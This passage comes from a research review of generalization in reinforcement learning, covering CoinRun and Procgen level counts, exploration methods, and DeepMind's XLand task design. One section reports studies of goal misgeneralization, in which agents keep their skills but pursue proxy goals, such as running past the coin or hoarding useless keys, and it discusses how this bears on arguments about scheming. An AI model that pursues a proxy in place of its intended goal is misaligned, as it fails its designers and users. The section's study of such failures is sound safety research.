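The gains on mazes and language are reasonable evidence that one network can reuse skills such as finding its way or following instructions across related tasks. They are much weaker evidence that the agent learns to experiment. The network gets no task label, but the opening view often identifies the task, as the coloured border did in the two-version Breakout. A laser-tag arena, for example, looks nothing like a screen of pictures. Neither the IMPALA nor the PopArt experiments tested whether the agent acts to gain information when the view leaves the task unclear.

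The memory study comes closer. In one task, the stronger agent had to find an invisible goal, and was then moved to a random place and had to return to it. It reached the goal faster each time within an episode, so it was using what it had found. But searching for the goal was also the only way to earn reward, so the agent never had to give up reward for information, unlike the bandit agent of Wang and colleagues, which did so when it pulled the eleventh arm.

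Even if someone had measured persistence in DMLab-30, it would be hard to attribute it to training on many tasks. To encourage exploration, Espeholt and colleagues rescaled rewards so that a gain of 1 counted as about 3.8 and a penalty of 1 as only about 0.23. They also gave the network a bonus for keeping its action probabilities spread out. An agent trained this way has little reason to stop after a penalty, and its attempts will vary partly by chance. The experts trained with the same rescaled rewards, so comparing how they and the single network behave after repeated failure could have isolated an effect of breadth, but the published comparison covers only scores.

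## 2018 to 2021: how many levels an agent needs in CoinRun and Procgen

Only two of the DMLab-30 tasks had held-out versions, so the suite could not show how much variety an agent needs before it can handle something new. Researchers at OpenAI studied this question by training agents on different numbers of levels from the same game and comparing how well the agents played levels they had never seen.

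### The generalization gap in CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle or running out of time after 1,000 steps ends the episode. The coin is the only source of reward. Because it always sits at the far right, other researchers later moved it to test whether agents had learned to pursue the coin or just to run right.

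A program builds each level from a number, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited. Cobbe and colleagues trained eight agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and a ninth on new levels throughout. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so agents with fewer levels played each one more often. The team tested the agents, without further training, on held-out levels from the same generator. They ran the experiment five times with fresh training sets.

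Agents that trained on 500 levels averaged 99.16 on those levels and 80.25 on new ones, so their generalization gap was

99.16 − 80.25 = 18.91.

The published table gives no unit, but the scores are probably percentages of levels completed, since only the coin earns reward and the highest values are just under 100. If so, the agents failed about one in five new levels, but fewer than one in a hundred of the levels they had trained on. These agents used the image-processing network from IMPALA, and the team also tried a shallower network with three layers.

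| Training levels | IMPALA network: training | Held-out | Gap | Shallower network: training | Held-out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.3 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 17.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.8 |

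The number of levels an agent needs depends on the network and even more on the game. In random mazes where the agent saw only the area around it, the IMPALA network with added memory still had a gap of 11.7 points between training and test performance after training on 16,000 levels. The gap closed at about 128,000 levels.

An agent can have a small gap between its scores on training levels and new levels and still play badly. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) point out in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that a random policy has no gap, because it plays equally badly everywhere. When trained on 16,000 levels, the shallower network had a gap of under 2 points but scored 10 points less than the IMPALA network on new levels.

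Cobbe and colleagues also tested ways to help agents trained on 500 levels do better on new ones. Standard techniques against memorization, such as covering random patches of the screen with coloured rectangles, all raised the score on held-out levels. Making the agent act more randomly during training helped more than any of them. The team either replaced some of its actions with random ones or rewarded it for spreading probability more evenly across its possible actions.

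### Why training scores can rise with more levels

A network usually does a little worse on each level when it has more levels to learn. In CoinRun, the shallower network's training score fell from 99.5 with 100 levels to 88.9 with 8,000. CoinRun-Platforms is a harder version with larger levels and several coins scattered over platforms, and the agent has to search for them and sometimes retrace its steps. There, training scores fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, but then rose to 13.8 with about 100,000 and 16.0 with unlimited levels. Held-out scores rose throughout, from 2.2 to 15.9.

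Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. Some generated levels are easier than others, and an agent with many levels is more likely to learn skills that work across them. Those skills help it on training levels that it could not have solved by practising only those levels. The levels in this experiment came in no chosen order, whereas DeepMind's 2023 XLand agents trained with a curriculum that picked which levels to replay.

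An experiment from the later Procgen work supports this explanation. Cobbe and colleagues picked one difficult level in each of eight games and trained an agent on that level alone. After 200 million steps, the agents' average score was zero in all eight games, because random play almost never reached a reward they could learn from. Because the researchers deliberately picked hard levels, the result does not separate the effect of training on one level from the effect of training on a hard one. It shows that an agent can fail to learn a level within its abilities if it has no easier levels to learn from.

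### Sixteen games and a standard test

CoinRun became one of the sixteen games in Procgen. In Maze, a mouse looks for cheese. In Heist, the player collects coloured keys to open the locks around a gem, and in Miner a robot digs for diamonds while avoiding falling boulders. The games share a screen size and a set of 15 actions, but the researchers trained a separate network for each game.

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on the full range of levels each generator can produce. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that limits how far the policy can change at each update. In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much worse on new ones. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap, and in many games the training scores also rose once the set was large enough.

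Running all these sizes takes a lot of computing power, so the team recommended two standard tests. In hard mode, the agent trains on 500 levels for 200 million steps. In easy mode, which needs about an eighth of the computing power, it trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps. In most games, both modes have far too few levels to close the gap, so the tests measure how well a method generalizes from limited variety.

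Researchers normalize each game's score before averaging over games, much as they do for DMLab-30, but 0 is the score of an agent trained without seeing the screen and 1 is roughly the best attainable score.

The team also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, roughly as in an Atari game. Each episode began on the first level, and the agent had to complete each level to reach the next. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the team shuffled the order at test time, the agents' scores showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

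### The 2020 competition

*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in which entrants tried to improve on PPO. The competition had 545 registered participants, and ten teams reached the final. Each team submitted a training program, which the organizers ran on the sixteen public games and four secret ones. For each game, the program was limited to 8 million steps and two hours on one graphics processor. In the generalization track it was also limited to 200 levels, while the other track had no limit on levels.

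The entrants had not seen the secret games, so they could not succeed by tuning their methods to the public ones. The secret games did not test whether an agent could play a game it had never trained on, because each program trained a new network on each game before the test.

| Entry | Score with 200 levels | Score with unlimited levels |
|---|---|---|
| Winning team | 0.608 | 0.768 |
| Runner-up in the 200-level track | 0.529 | 0.670 |
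| Organizers' PPO baseline | 0.200 | 0.370 |

These scores are normalized and averaged over the twenty games. Each entry's score is the best of three trials, which biases it slightly upward. The winning team used an extension of PPO that trains the policy and the value estimates partly in separate phases. They also shifted the images at random during training and rescaled rewards. The runner-up kept ordinary PPO, tuned its settings carefully and added a penalty on large weights, but found that altering the images did not help. Since plain PPO improved so much with tuning, a higher score on Procgen is not always evidence of a new idea.

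Another finalist, a team called Gamma, found that when the agent always took its most probable action, it got stuck whenever a wrong action left it in the same place, because it then chose the same action again. Picking actions at random according to the policy's probabilities avoided this but led to careless deaths. The team compromised by making the probable actions more probable without ruling out the others.

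### What too few levels leave uncertain

Memorization explains why an agent does worse on new levels, but not why it cannot recover from its mistakes there. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) offer an explanation in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. They imagine a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo, either by reading a hand-drawn map or by looking through the windows of each enclosure. Looking through the windows works 95% of the time in any zoo. The robot learns to read every training map perfectly, so training always favours the map. If it reads only 80% of the maps in new zoos correctly, it would do better there to look through the windows.

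Nothing in the zoo is hidden from the robot, since the map shows where the otters are. The uncertainty is about how to read the map, because many ways of reading it fit all the training zoos and disagree about new ones. Ghosh and colleagues treat each of these possibilities as a separate world. A test episode is then equivalent to an episode in a world drawn at random from those consistent with the training experience D, without the agent knowing which one it is in. If the initial probabilities of the worlds are right, the expected score of a policy π on new levels is

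J(π) = Σ P(M | D) · J_M(π), summed over the possible worlds M,

where J_M(π) is the policy's score in world M. Ordinary training maximizes something else, the score on the training levels, where the agent has had enough practice to know what works. More levels help because they rule out more of the wrong worlds. With few levels, the best policy is often one that finds out which world it is in, or that does reasonably well in all of them.

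### Guessing again after a failure

Ghosh and colleagues use a guessing game to demonstrate the problem. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and must choose one of ten labels. A correct guess ends the episode. After a wrong guess, the agent loses 1 point and guesses again at the same picture, up to 20 times.

An agent trained with a standard algorithm on 10,000 pictures either labelled a new picture correctly on its first guess or repeated the same wrong label until the episode ended. Once it had learned the labels of the training pictures, its first guess on them was always right, so training gave it no reason to try a different label after a wrong guess.

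Suppose an agent's experience implies that a new picture has a 0.6 probability of being a coat, 0.3 of being a shirt and 0.1 of being a dress. An agent that always guesses "coat" is wrong 40% of the time and loses 20 points on each picture it gets wrong, an average of 8 points per picture. An agent that works by elimination guesses "coat", then "shirt", then "dress", losing one point per wrong guess. It loses nothing if the item is a coat, one point if it is a shirt and two if it is a dress, an average of 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 points.

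Elimination needs memory of the earlier guesses. An agent without memory can do no better than guess at random with fixed probabilities. If it guesses label y with probability π(y), and y is correct, it makes 1/π(y) − 1 mistakes on average. Let p(y) be the probability that label y is correct. Ignoring the limit of 20 guesses, the average cost over all labels is

Σ p(y)/π(y) − 1,

which is smallest when π(y) is proportional to the square root of p(y). In the example, this means guessing "coat" 47% of the time, "shirt" 33% and "dress" 19%, at an average cost of about 1.7. That is worse than elimination but far better than repeating "coat".

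Ghosh and colleagues compared the trained agent with one that guessed at random after its first mistake and one that worked by elimination. All three performed equally well in training, and the trained agent did worst on new pictures. The researchers programmed the two better strategies themselves, so the experiment shows that trying other labels after a mistake would help on new pictures, but it does not show that training produces this behaviour. Training on more pictures would make the agent's first guess right more often, but would not by itself teach it to try another label as long as it could learn all the training answers. By contrast, the bandit agents of Wang and colleagues learned to respond to failure because they could not know in advance which arm would give a reward.

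Making an agent act randomly everywhere is not enough either. Another of the paper's examples is a branching path with a goal at either the far left or the far right. An agent without memory should choose at random only at the first turn, where it does not know which side the goal is on, and then keep going the same way. This reaches the goal half the time. If there are ten turns and the agent strays with probability 0.1 at each of the last nine, its chance falls to 0.5 × 0.9⁹, or about 19%.

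Ghosh and colleagues turned this idea into a method called LEEP. It trains four policies on different, overlapping samples of the 200 levels and penalizes each for disagreeing with the combined policy. On new levels LEEP beat PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in BigFish. With only 50 Maze levels, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training until it was below that of the untrained network, which moved at random. LEEP's score did not fall this way.

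### Does exploring more help on new levels?

Exploration could help an agent during training, by teaching it about situations it will meet later, or during the test itself. Jiang and colleagues studied exploration during training. In a small grid, they always started the agent in one corner during training and in a different corner at test time. Both learning methods they compared found the best route from the training corner. The method that explored mostly through random detours often failed from the new corner, while the one that favoured rarely tried actions reliably found the best route there too. The best route in training did not pass near the new corner, so the agent had to explore beyond that route to learn what to do there.

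Jiang and colleagues built EDE for Procgen. It trains several estimates of the return from each action, and during training the agent favours actions whose estimates disagree, because more experience would improve those estimates. On the easy-mode test, EDE's median normalized score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the algorithm it extends. Its mean was close to that of IDAAC, the strongest earlier method, which is based on PPO. Two other exploration methods did worse than a basic algorithm without them, apparently because they could not tell uncertainty that experience would remove from uncertainty that it would not. Jiang and colleagues also point out that better exploration speeds up learning on the training levels, which may partly explain the higher held-out scores.

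Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, studied exploration during the test. They trained agents on a reward unrelated to winning. At each step, the reward was larger the more the current screen differed from the most similar screens earlier in the episode. In Maze, this taught the agent to visit everywhere it could reach and to avoid the cheese, which would have ended the episode.

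| Game, trained on 200 levels | Gap when trained to explore | Gap when trained on the game's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7% | 38.8% |
| Jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| Miner | 4.3% | 13.1% |

The table's two columns use different measures, new screens for the exploring agents and game reward for the others. The exploring agents also had memory, which the others lacked because it made reward-trained agents perform worse. Still, the table suggests that learning how to search carries over to new mazes much better than learning how to reach the cheese. Zisselman and colleagues used this finding in ExpGen, which trains a group of reward-seeking agents alongside the exploring one. When the group agrees on an action, ExpGen takes it, and otherwise the exploring agent acts. ExpGen solved 83% of new mazes, against 66% for the best earlier method, and 74% of new Heist levels. The researchers wrote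 the rule for when to explore, so the result shows that experimentation helps, but not that training on varied levels produces it.

They also tested an agent that had to experiment to succeed. They hid the maze's walls and goal, so the agent could find walls only by trying to move. With memory and 128 training mazes, it solved 85% of those mazes but did about as well as random play on new ones. They argue that such an agent can learn to bump into walls until it recognizes which of the 128 mazes it is in, then follow a memorized route. The success rates fit this explanation but do not confirm it. If they are right, the agent acted to gain information that was useful only in its training mazes.

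*Explore-Go* (2024) describes another attempt on Procgen, which added a separate agent, trained to seek novelty, that only explored for up to 200 steps. The researchers suspected that this agent explored poorly, as methods designed for a single environment often do when a program generates the levels, so the attempt is weak evidence about whether good exploration helps.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

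Recent Procgen scores are hard to rank, because researchers evaluate agents differently. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, audited the published code of twelve projects from 2019 to 2025. Eleven tested on held-out levels, and six of those reported a running average over several versions of the agent during training, not the score of the finished agent. Keshari, an independent researcher, also trained PPO agents on 200 easy-mode levels in eight games and compared their held-out scores with random play on the same levels. Four of the games show how much the results vary:

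| Game | Random play | Trained agent, sampling its actions | Trained agent, most probable action | Approximate maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 32.4 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 13 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 10 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 10 |

These scores are well below the best on the benchmark. The agents trained for only 8 million steps, about a third of the standard amount, and without the reward rescaling that the winning competition team found important. But they show that a standard algorithm can fail to generalize from 200 levels.

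In Miner and Heist, agents that always took their most probable action did worse than random play. Keshari suggests that they may repeat a failing route, as the guessing agent repeated its wrong label, where random play would eventually find a way through. The study did not test this directly. It did test another explanation, that the policy splits its preference for one move among several buttons that do the same thing, but agents still did worse than random play in both games when those probabilities were added together before choosing.

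In Heist, longer training did not improve the agents' score on new levels. After 25 million steps, they averaged 6.94 on their 200 training levels, compared with 3.54 for random play.

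## 2021 to 2026: agents that generalize their skills but pursue the wrong goal

With enough training levels, the CoinRun agents of Cobbe and colleagues completed almost every new level. But the coin was at the far right of all those levels, so an agent could earn a full score by running right without responding to the coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues tested for this by moving the coin in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022, first version 2021).

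They trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, using PPO and the IMPALA network without its memory. The coin was next to the right-hand wall in every training level, but in the test levels they put it at a random place within the agents' reach. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one its designers meant the reward to teach. An agent that died or got stuck on the changed levels would have lost its skills instead. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization requires two things. Training must be varied enough to teach skills that carry over, because otherwise the agent memorizes moves. There must also be a proxy, which is another goal that is correlated with the reward in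 training but not in the new setting.

### How often the agent hit the coin by accident

An agent that runs to the end of a level will sometimes touch the coin on the way, so the number of coins collected overstates how often it was aiming for them. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often a policy that ignores the coin would miss it. The agent missed the coin less often than this, so the coin may have influenced its path somewhat.

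Two replications suggest that the coin had little influence, if any, on the agent. In *CoinRun*, a report from the company Aligned AI, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a policy that only ever moved or jumped to the right. The team thinks the trained agent may have done better only because it avoided hazards. In one episode, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

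In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind used a different learning algorithm, a network with memory and almost 100 million training levels. Their agent also ran past coins in the middle of the level. It earned nearly the same reward when they made the coin invisible, so when it did collect a coin, it probably did so by accident.

### Mazes, keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in three other games. In one, a mouse searched randomly generated mazes for cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse went to the corner anyway.

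In the next game, the agent couldn't rely on position, because the yellow diagonal line it had to reach was placed at random in a maze. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent could match either the colour or the shape of its old target. It went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way to the gem. This isn't clearly an error, because the training reward never determined whether colour or shape mattered. The result shows that the network's own tendencies can determine which goal an agent pursues when the reward is consistent with more than one.

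In the keys-and-chests game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying. Langosco and colleagues measured a much lower average reward in the test levels than in training. They observed these two behaviours by watching episodes and did not report how often either occurred.

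### The number of levels and the kind of variation

All four agents trained on a great variety of levels, but in each game one feature that mattered never changed.

| Game | Varied between training levels | Same in all training levels | Behaviour when that feature changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | platforms, obstacles, enemies | coin at the right-hand end | ran to the right-hand end |
| Maze with cheese | walls | cheese in the upper right corner | went to the upper right corner |
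| Maze with a line | walls, position of the target | target both yellow and a line | usually went to the yellow object |
| Keys and chests | walls, positions of objects | twice as many chests as keys | collected keys it could not use |

More levels of the same kind would not have helped. Compare a policy that goes to the coin with one that runs to the end, and suppose that both always survive. Going to the coin always earns 10. Say that running to the end hits a randomly placed coin 55% of the time, roughly the rate Armstrong and colleagues measured for always moving right. If a share α of training levels have randomly placed coins, running to the end earns an average of

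10(1 − α) + 5.5α = 10 − 4.5α.

When α is 0, going to the coin and running to the end both earn 10, so nothing in training favours going to the coin, however many levels there are. The generalization gap would not reveal the problem either, because held-out levels from the same generator also have the coin at the end. When α is 0.02, running to the end earns 9.91, less than 1% below the maximum.

Langosco and colleagues found that misgeneralization fell sharply when 2% of the training levels (about 2,000 of their usual 100,000) had randomly placed coins, and that further randomization reduced it more. Shah and colleagues instead varied the coin's position slightly in every level. When coins were spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level, their agent learned to collect coins anywhere in it.

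CoinRun may be an easy case, though. In the cheese maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and the agent kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues used simple grid versions of these games and tested much smaller shares of levels that separate the proxy from the true goal, down to 1 in 100,000. With ordinary training, agents misgeneralized in the cheese maze and in keys and chests until about 10% of levels were of this kind. About 1% was enough in a game where the cheese normally sat on a dish, so the share needed seems to depend on the game.

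### Features that are harder to notice

The need to move the coin is easy to see in hindsight, but Shah and colleagues also describe failures where the feature that stayed constant in training is less obvious.

In one of their games, agents collect apples for reward and lose points when monsters catch them. Shields earn nothing but destroy any monster that runs into the agent. An agent trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around and learned to concentrate on shields. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields instead of apples. Only the episode length had changed, but by destroying the monsters the agent had reached a situation it rarely met in training. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

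An agent called MEDAL-ADR had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed with every episode. It received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner sometimes showed the correct order and might leave partway through, so the agent learned to follow the partner and remember the order. Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order and never left. The agent kept following it and scored far below a policy that moved at random.

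The agent observed each penalty, so it had the information it needed to stop following its partner and try another order. It kept following because doing otherwise had never been worthwhile in training. This was not persistence, because the agent only repeated the same failed action. Like the agent of Ghosh and colleagues that kept guessing the same wrong label, it had trained where its first strategy always worked.

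Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce misgeneralization, so the examples do not show how common it is. MEDAL-ADR is better evidence because another team built it for a different purpose, although the misleading partner was still a deliberate test.

### Is "move right" a goal?

One objection is that "pursuing the wrong goal" overstates the behaviour of an agent that has learned to move right while dodging obstacles. A thermostat with a misplaced sensor also capably produces the wrong result, and hardly anyone would say it has the wrong goal.

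Langosco and colleagues anticipate part of this objection in their formal definition, which compares two explanations of an agent's path τ. On one, the agent is aiming at some reward R. On the other, it is a "device", a fixed rule d that maps observations to actions. Each explanation gives the path a probability, averaged over the possible rewards or rules according to how plausible each was beforehand:

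p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over the rewards R, and

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over the rules d.

The agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward in the test and p_agent is larger than p_device on average. To try out the definition, the team generated paths on a 20-by-20 grid. Some took the shortest route from random starting points to where the target used to be, like the mouse that went to the corner. The calculated probability that these came from a goal-directed agent was 0.9999. Others wandered at random until they reached a memorized route, and for these the probability was 0.07.

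The definition separates the two kinds of failure, but the researchers constructed these paths themselves rather than taking them from trained networks. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments. They did not apply it to the CoinRun agent, so the test does not resolve the objection for the agent that prompted it.

Another experiment tested directly whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the wall at the end or simply moving right. The researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The value estimate that PPO trains alongside the policy was highest just before the wall, and it did not change noticeably when a coin was visible. The policy and the value estimate had therefore learned different proxies, moving right and being near the wall, instead of getting the coin.

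The agent goes through the wall, so the wall isn't its destination, but a reflex to move right would also explain this. The cheese maze answers the objection better, because moving in a fixed direction won't get the mouse around the walls to the corner of an unfamiliar maze. Calling the corner its goal is useful because it lets us predict where the mouse ends up in mazes it has never seen.

Shah and colleagues define the term more loosely. They count behaviour as consistent with a goal if it achieves that goal well in the given setting, even if the agent does not represent the goal internally or have any "desire" for it. They also require that the agent could achieve the intended goal in the test setting after a little further training, which excludes agents that are too incompetent to do so. This definition answers the objection because it claims only that the agent behaves as though it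 had the wrong goal, and leaves open whether anything inside the agent resembles a goal.

The looser definition limits what the experiments can show. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, in which a trained model searches for actions that serve some objective. Anyone using these results in an argument about scheming needs further evidence that an agent plans towards its goal.

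### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Designers could address this by varying the right features during training, but they have to know which ones those are. Shah and colleagues point out that many features stay fixed during any training and nobody can anticipate them all. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead tried to have the training process itself find levels that reveal a wrong goal.

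Their method uses regret, which is the best possible return on a level minus the return the agent gets. In the CoinRun calculation above, running to the end lowers the average return by only 0.09 when 2% of coins are random, but on a level where the agent misses the coin, its regret is the full 10. Ordinary training maximizes the average return, so these rare levels have little effect on it. In minimax-regret training, an adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is largest, which here are the ones where it misses the coin, and training looks for the policy that makes this largest regret as small as possible.

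Abdel Sadek and colleagues scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and consider training that only gets within ε of the best possible score. They prove that ordinary training can then settle on a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere, if the share of levels that separate the proxy from the true goal is at most ε. They also prove that a policy within ε of the best minimax-regret score is within ε of the best possible return on any mixture of the levels, including mixtures it never met in training. The proof assumes that the agent can observe which level it is in, that training can include the levels that separate the two goals, and that the reward is correct on those levels.

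Real training can only approximate this. One method stores levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL, a more flexible method, also randomly changes the stored levels. In the cheese maze, all the regret-based methods trained agents to pursue the cheese when only 1% of levels had it away from the corner, while ordinary training needed about 10%. When a separate program calculated each level's exact best return for ACCEL to use, the method was robust in all three games even when just 1 level in 100,000 was revealing.

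Outside simple games, researchers usually can't calculate the best possible return on a level, but they can substitute the highest return the agent has achieved there. In keys and chests this substitute failed, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. The levels that would reveal the wrong goal had few chests, so the agent was unlikely to get a high return on them by chance. Its best return and estimated regret therefore stayed low, and training passed over the levels the agent most needed.

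A method that only replays levels cannot find revealing ones if the training levels include none. ACCEL succeeded in that case only when its random changes could create revealing levels, for example by moving the cheese. Designers no longer have to know the right proportion of revealing levels, but they still need a generator that can produce them.

### Letting a person choose between possible goals

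Armstrong and colleagues used another approach, called concept extrapolation. Their agent explored 50 test levels without receiving any reward. Their algorithm then compared images from these levels with rewarded and unrewarded images from training, and produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end.

An agent trained on the average of the two guesses collected the coin in 65.42% of levels. Alternatively, a person could look at an example image for each guess and pick the guess whose image showed the intended goal. After 100,000 further steps of training on that guess, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels, about 13 percentage points more than the standard agent.

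The paper's title overstates the result by claiming to solve goal misgeneralization in CoinRun. The best agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and without results for an agent trained on randomly placed coins, we can't easily tell how many of these misses were avoidable. A person's choice between two possible rewards gives the method new reward information, although the team stresses that it uses none. The agents also trained further in the test environment, so their scores are not zero-shot like the standard agent's. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result hard for others to check.

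### Predicting the goal from the training history

Most of these experiments start from a failure and explain it afterwards. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, instead tried to predict from an agent's training which objects it would pursue. They trained 298 agents to move through small, randomly generated mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one target, and others trained on one and then another. Some training mazes also contained a distractor, an object that had no effect on reward.

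The researchers then placed pairs of objects in new mazes and counted which one each agent reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. Training had not rewarded consistent choices between unfamiliar objects, but the agents were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, then predicted that the agent would choose the higher-scoring object in the remaining pairs. Leaving out near-ties, the predictions were right 89.73% of the time.

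Agents trained on one target and then another kept pursuing features of the first, even features that the second lacked. When the two targets shared a feature, the agents valued it more strongly and learned less about the second target's new features.

Brown and Young's model explains this by treating an object's value as the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training raises the target's value towards a fixed level. An agent that already values red needs only a small increase to reach that level for a red cross, so it learns little about crosses. Training without a distractor also gives it no direct reason to lower the value of other features.

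The model also predicts how far learning spreads from one object to another. Write φ for the list of an object's features, with 1 for each feature it has and 0 otherwise, and K for a table of how strongly learning about one feature affects another. If all values start at zero and the agent trains on a target g, the value of another object x relative to the target's is

value(x) / value(g) = (φₓ · Kφ_g) / (φ_g · Kφ_g).

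With the K that Brown and Young estimated from their data, the model predicts that after training on a red cross, a black cross has about 69% of the red cross's value, but a red ring has only about 25%. It therefore predicts that the agent will usually choose the black cross over the red ring.

The full model uses 57 numbers for all 298 agents. Leaving out near-ties again, it correctly predicted the more frequently chosen object in 87.71% of cases, on the same data used to fit it. A version that used only the last stage of training got 77.28%, and one that ignored the order of the stages got 87.10%, so the content of an agent's training mattered much more than its order. In a stricter test, the researchers fitted the model only to agents with one training stage and used it on agents with two. Its average error was about half that of assuming every outcome was equally likely.

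Agents trained on more distinct colours and shapes pursued more kinds of object in the tests, but most agents still ignored most objects. Training on more varied targets therefore did not give the agents a general goal that they pursued in every task.

The model's predictions may not carry over to other agents. Each agent came from a single training run, and all used the same algorithm and network design in eight-by-eight mazes. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but colour mattered more in the yellow-line experiment of Langosco and colleagues. Brown and Young's results suggest that this depends on the particular features, since their agent trained on a red cross mostly pursued crosses, while the one trained on a red diamond mostly pursued red objects.

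## 2021: how DeepMind built and trained the XLand agents

The agents that misgeneralized could learn their goal only from the reward, and in CoinRun the reward did not distinguish getting the coin from reaching the right-hand wall. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) instead gave each agent a description of its goal and changed the goal from one episode to the next. They trained the agents in XLand, a three-dimensional world that DeepMind built for the project.

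### Worlds, games and co-players

An XLand task combines a world, a game and the policies of the co-players. The world consists of a landscape of floors and ramps on several levels, with the objects and players in their starting positions. The objects are cubes, spheres, pyramids and flat slabs in black, purple or yellow. Each player carries one of two gadgets. The freeze gadget holds an object still for five seconds. The tagging gadget removes an object or another player for three seconds, then returns it to where it began.

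A landscape of nine by nine tiles has more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts. To favour worlds that are hard to get around, the team trained a separate agent only to get near one particular object. They started a collection with a single open room, then repeatedly altered a world from it and had this agent play the altered version 100 times. They kept the new world if the agent scored in at least one episode but in fewer than half. As the agent improved, the collection gained worlds with longer routes, forks and narrow paths.

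The game gives each player a goal, and the co-players affect how hard that goal is to reach. Suppose two players each earn reward for holding either a purple or a yellow sphere. If the co-player takes the purple one, the agent should go for the yellow one. If the co-player tags the agent on sight, the agent may first have to hide or tag the co-player.

### One goal and its reward

The team built goals from four relations: near, on, see and hold. Applied to the players, objects and coloured floors, these give 212 basic statements, such as "the black cube is on the orange floor". Each statement is true or false at any moment. A goal joins statements with "and" to form an option, and joins options with "or". For example, the agent's goal might be to

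- hold a purple sphere (φ₁) and be near a yellow sphere (φ₂), or
- be near a yellow sphere (φ₂) and see an opponent (φ₃) who is not holding the yellow sphere (φ₄).

Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, the reward in state s is

r(s) = min(φ₁φ₂ + φ₂φ₃φ₄, 1).

If the agent stands near the yellow sphere with empty hands and can see an opponent who also has empty hands, the first product is 0 and the second is 1, so the reward is 1. When the opponent picks up the yellow sphere, φ₄ becomes 0 and so does the reward. An episode lasts 900 steps, about two minutes, and the agent earns 1 for every step in which its goal holds, so it can earn at most 900.

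Hide-and-seek needs only one statement per player. The seeker's goal is to see the opponent, and the hider's goal is not to be seen. With three options of three statements each, there are more than 10¹⁸ different goals.

The agent sees its own goal, but not the other players' goals or its reward. DeepMind's announcement described the goal as text, but the network receives it as a table. Each row is one way to meet the goal and each column is a statement, with 1 where the statement must be true, −1 where it must be false and 0 where it does not matter. The agent also receives a first-person image and a few readings, such as whether it is holding something.

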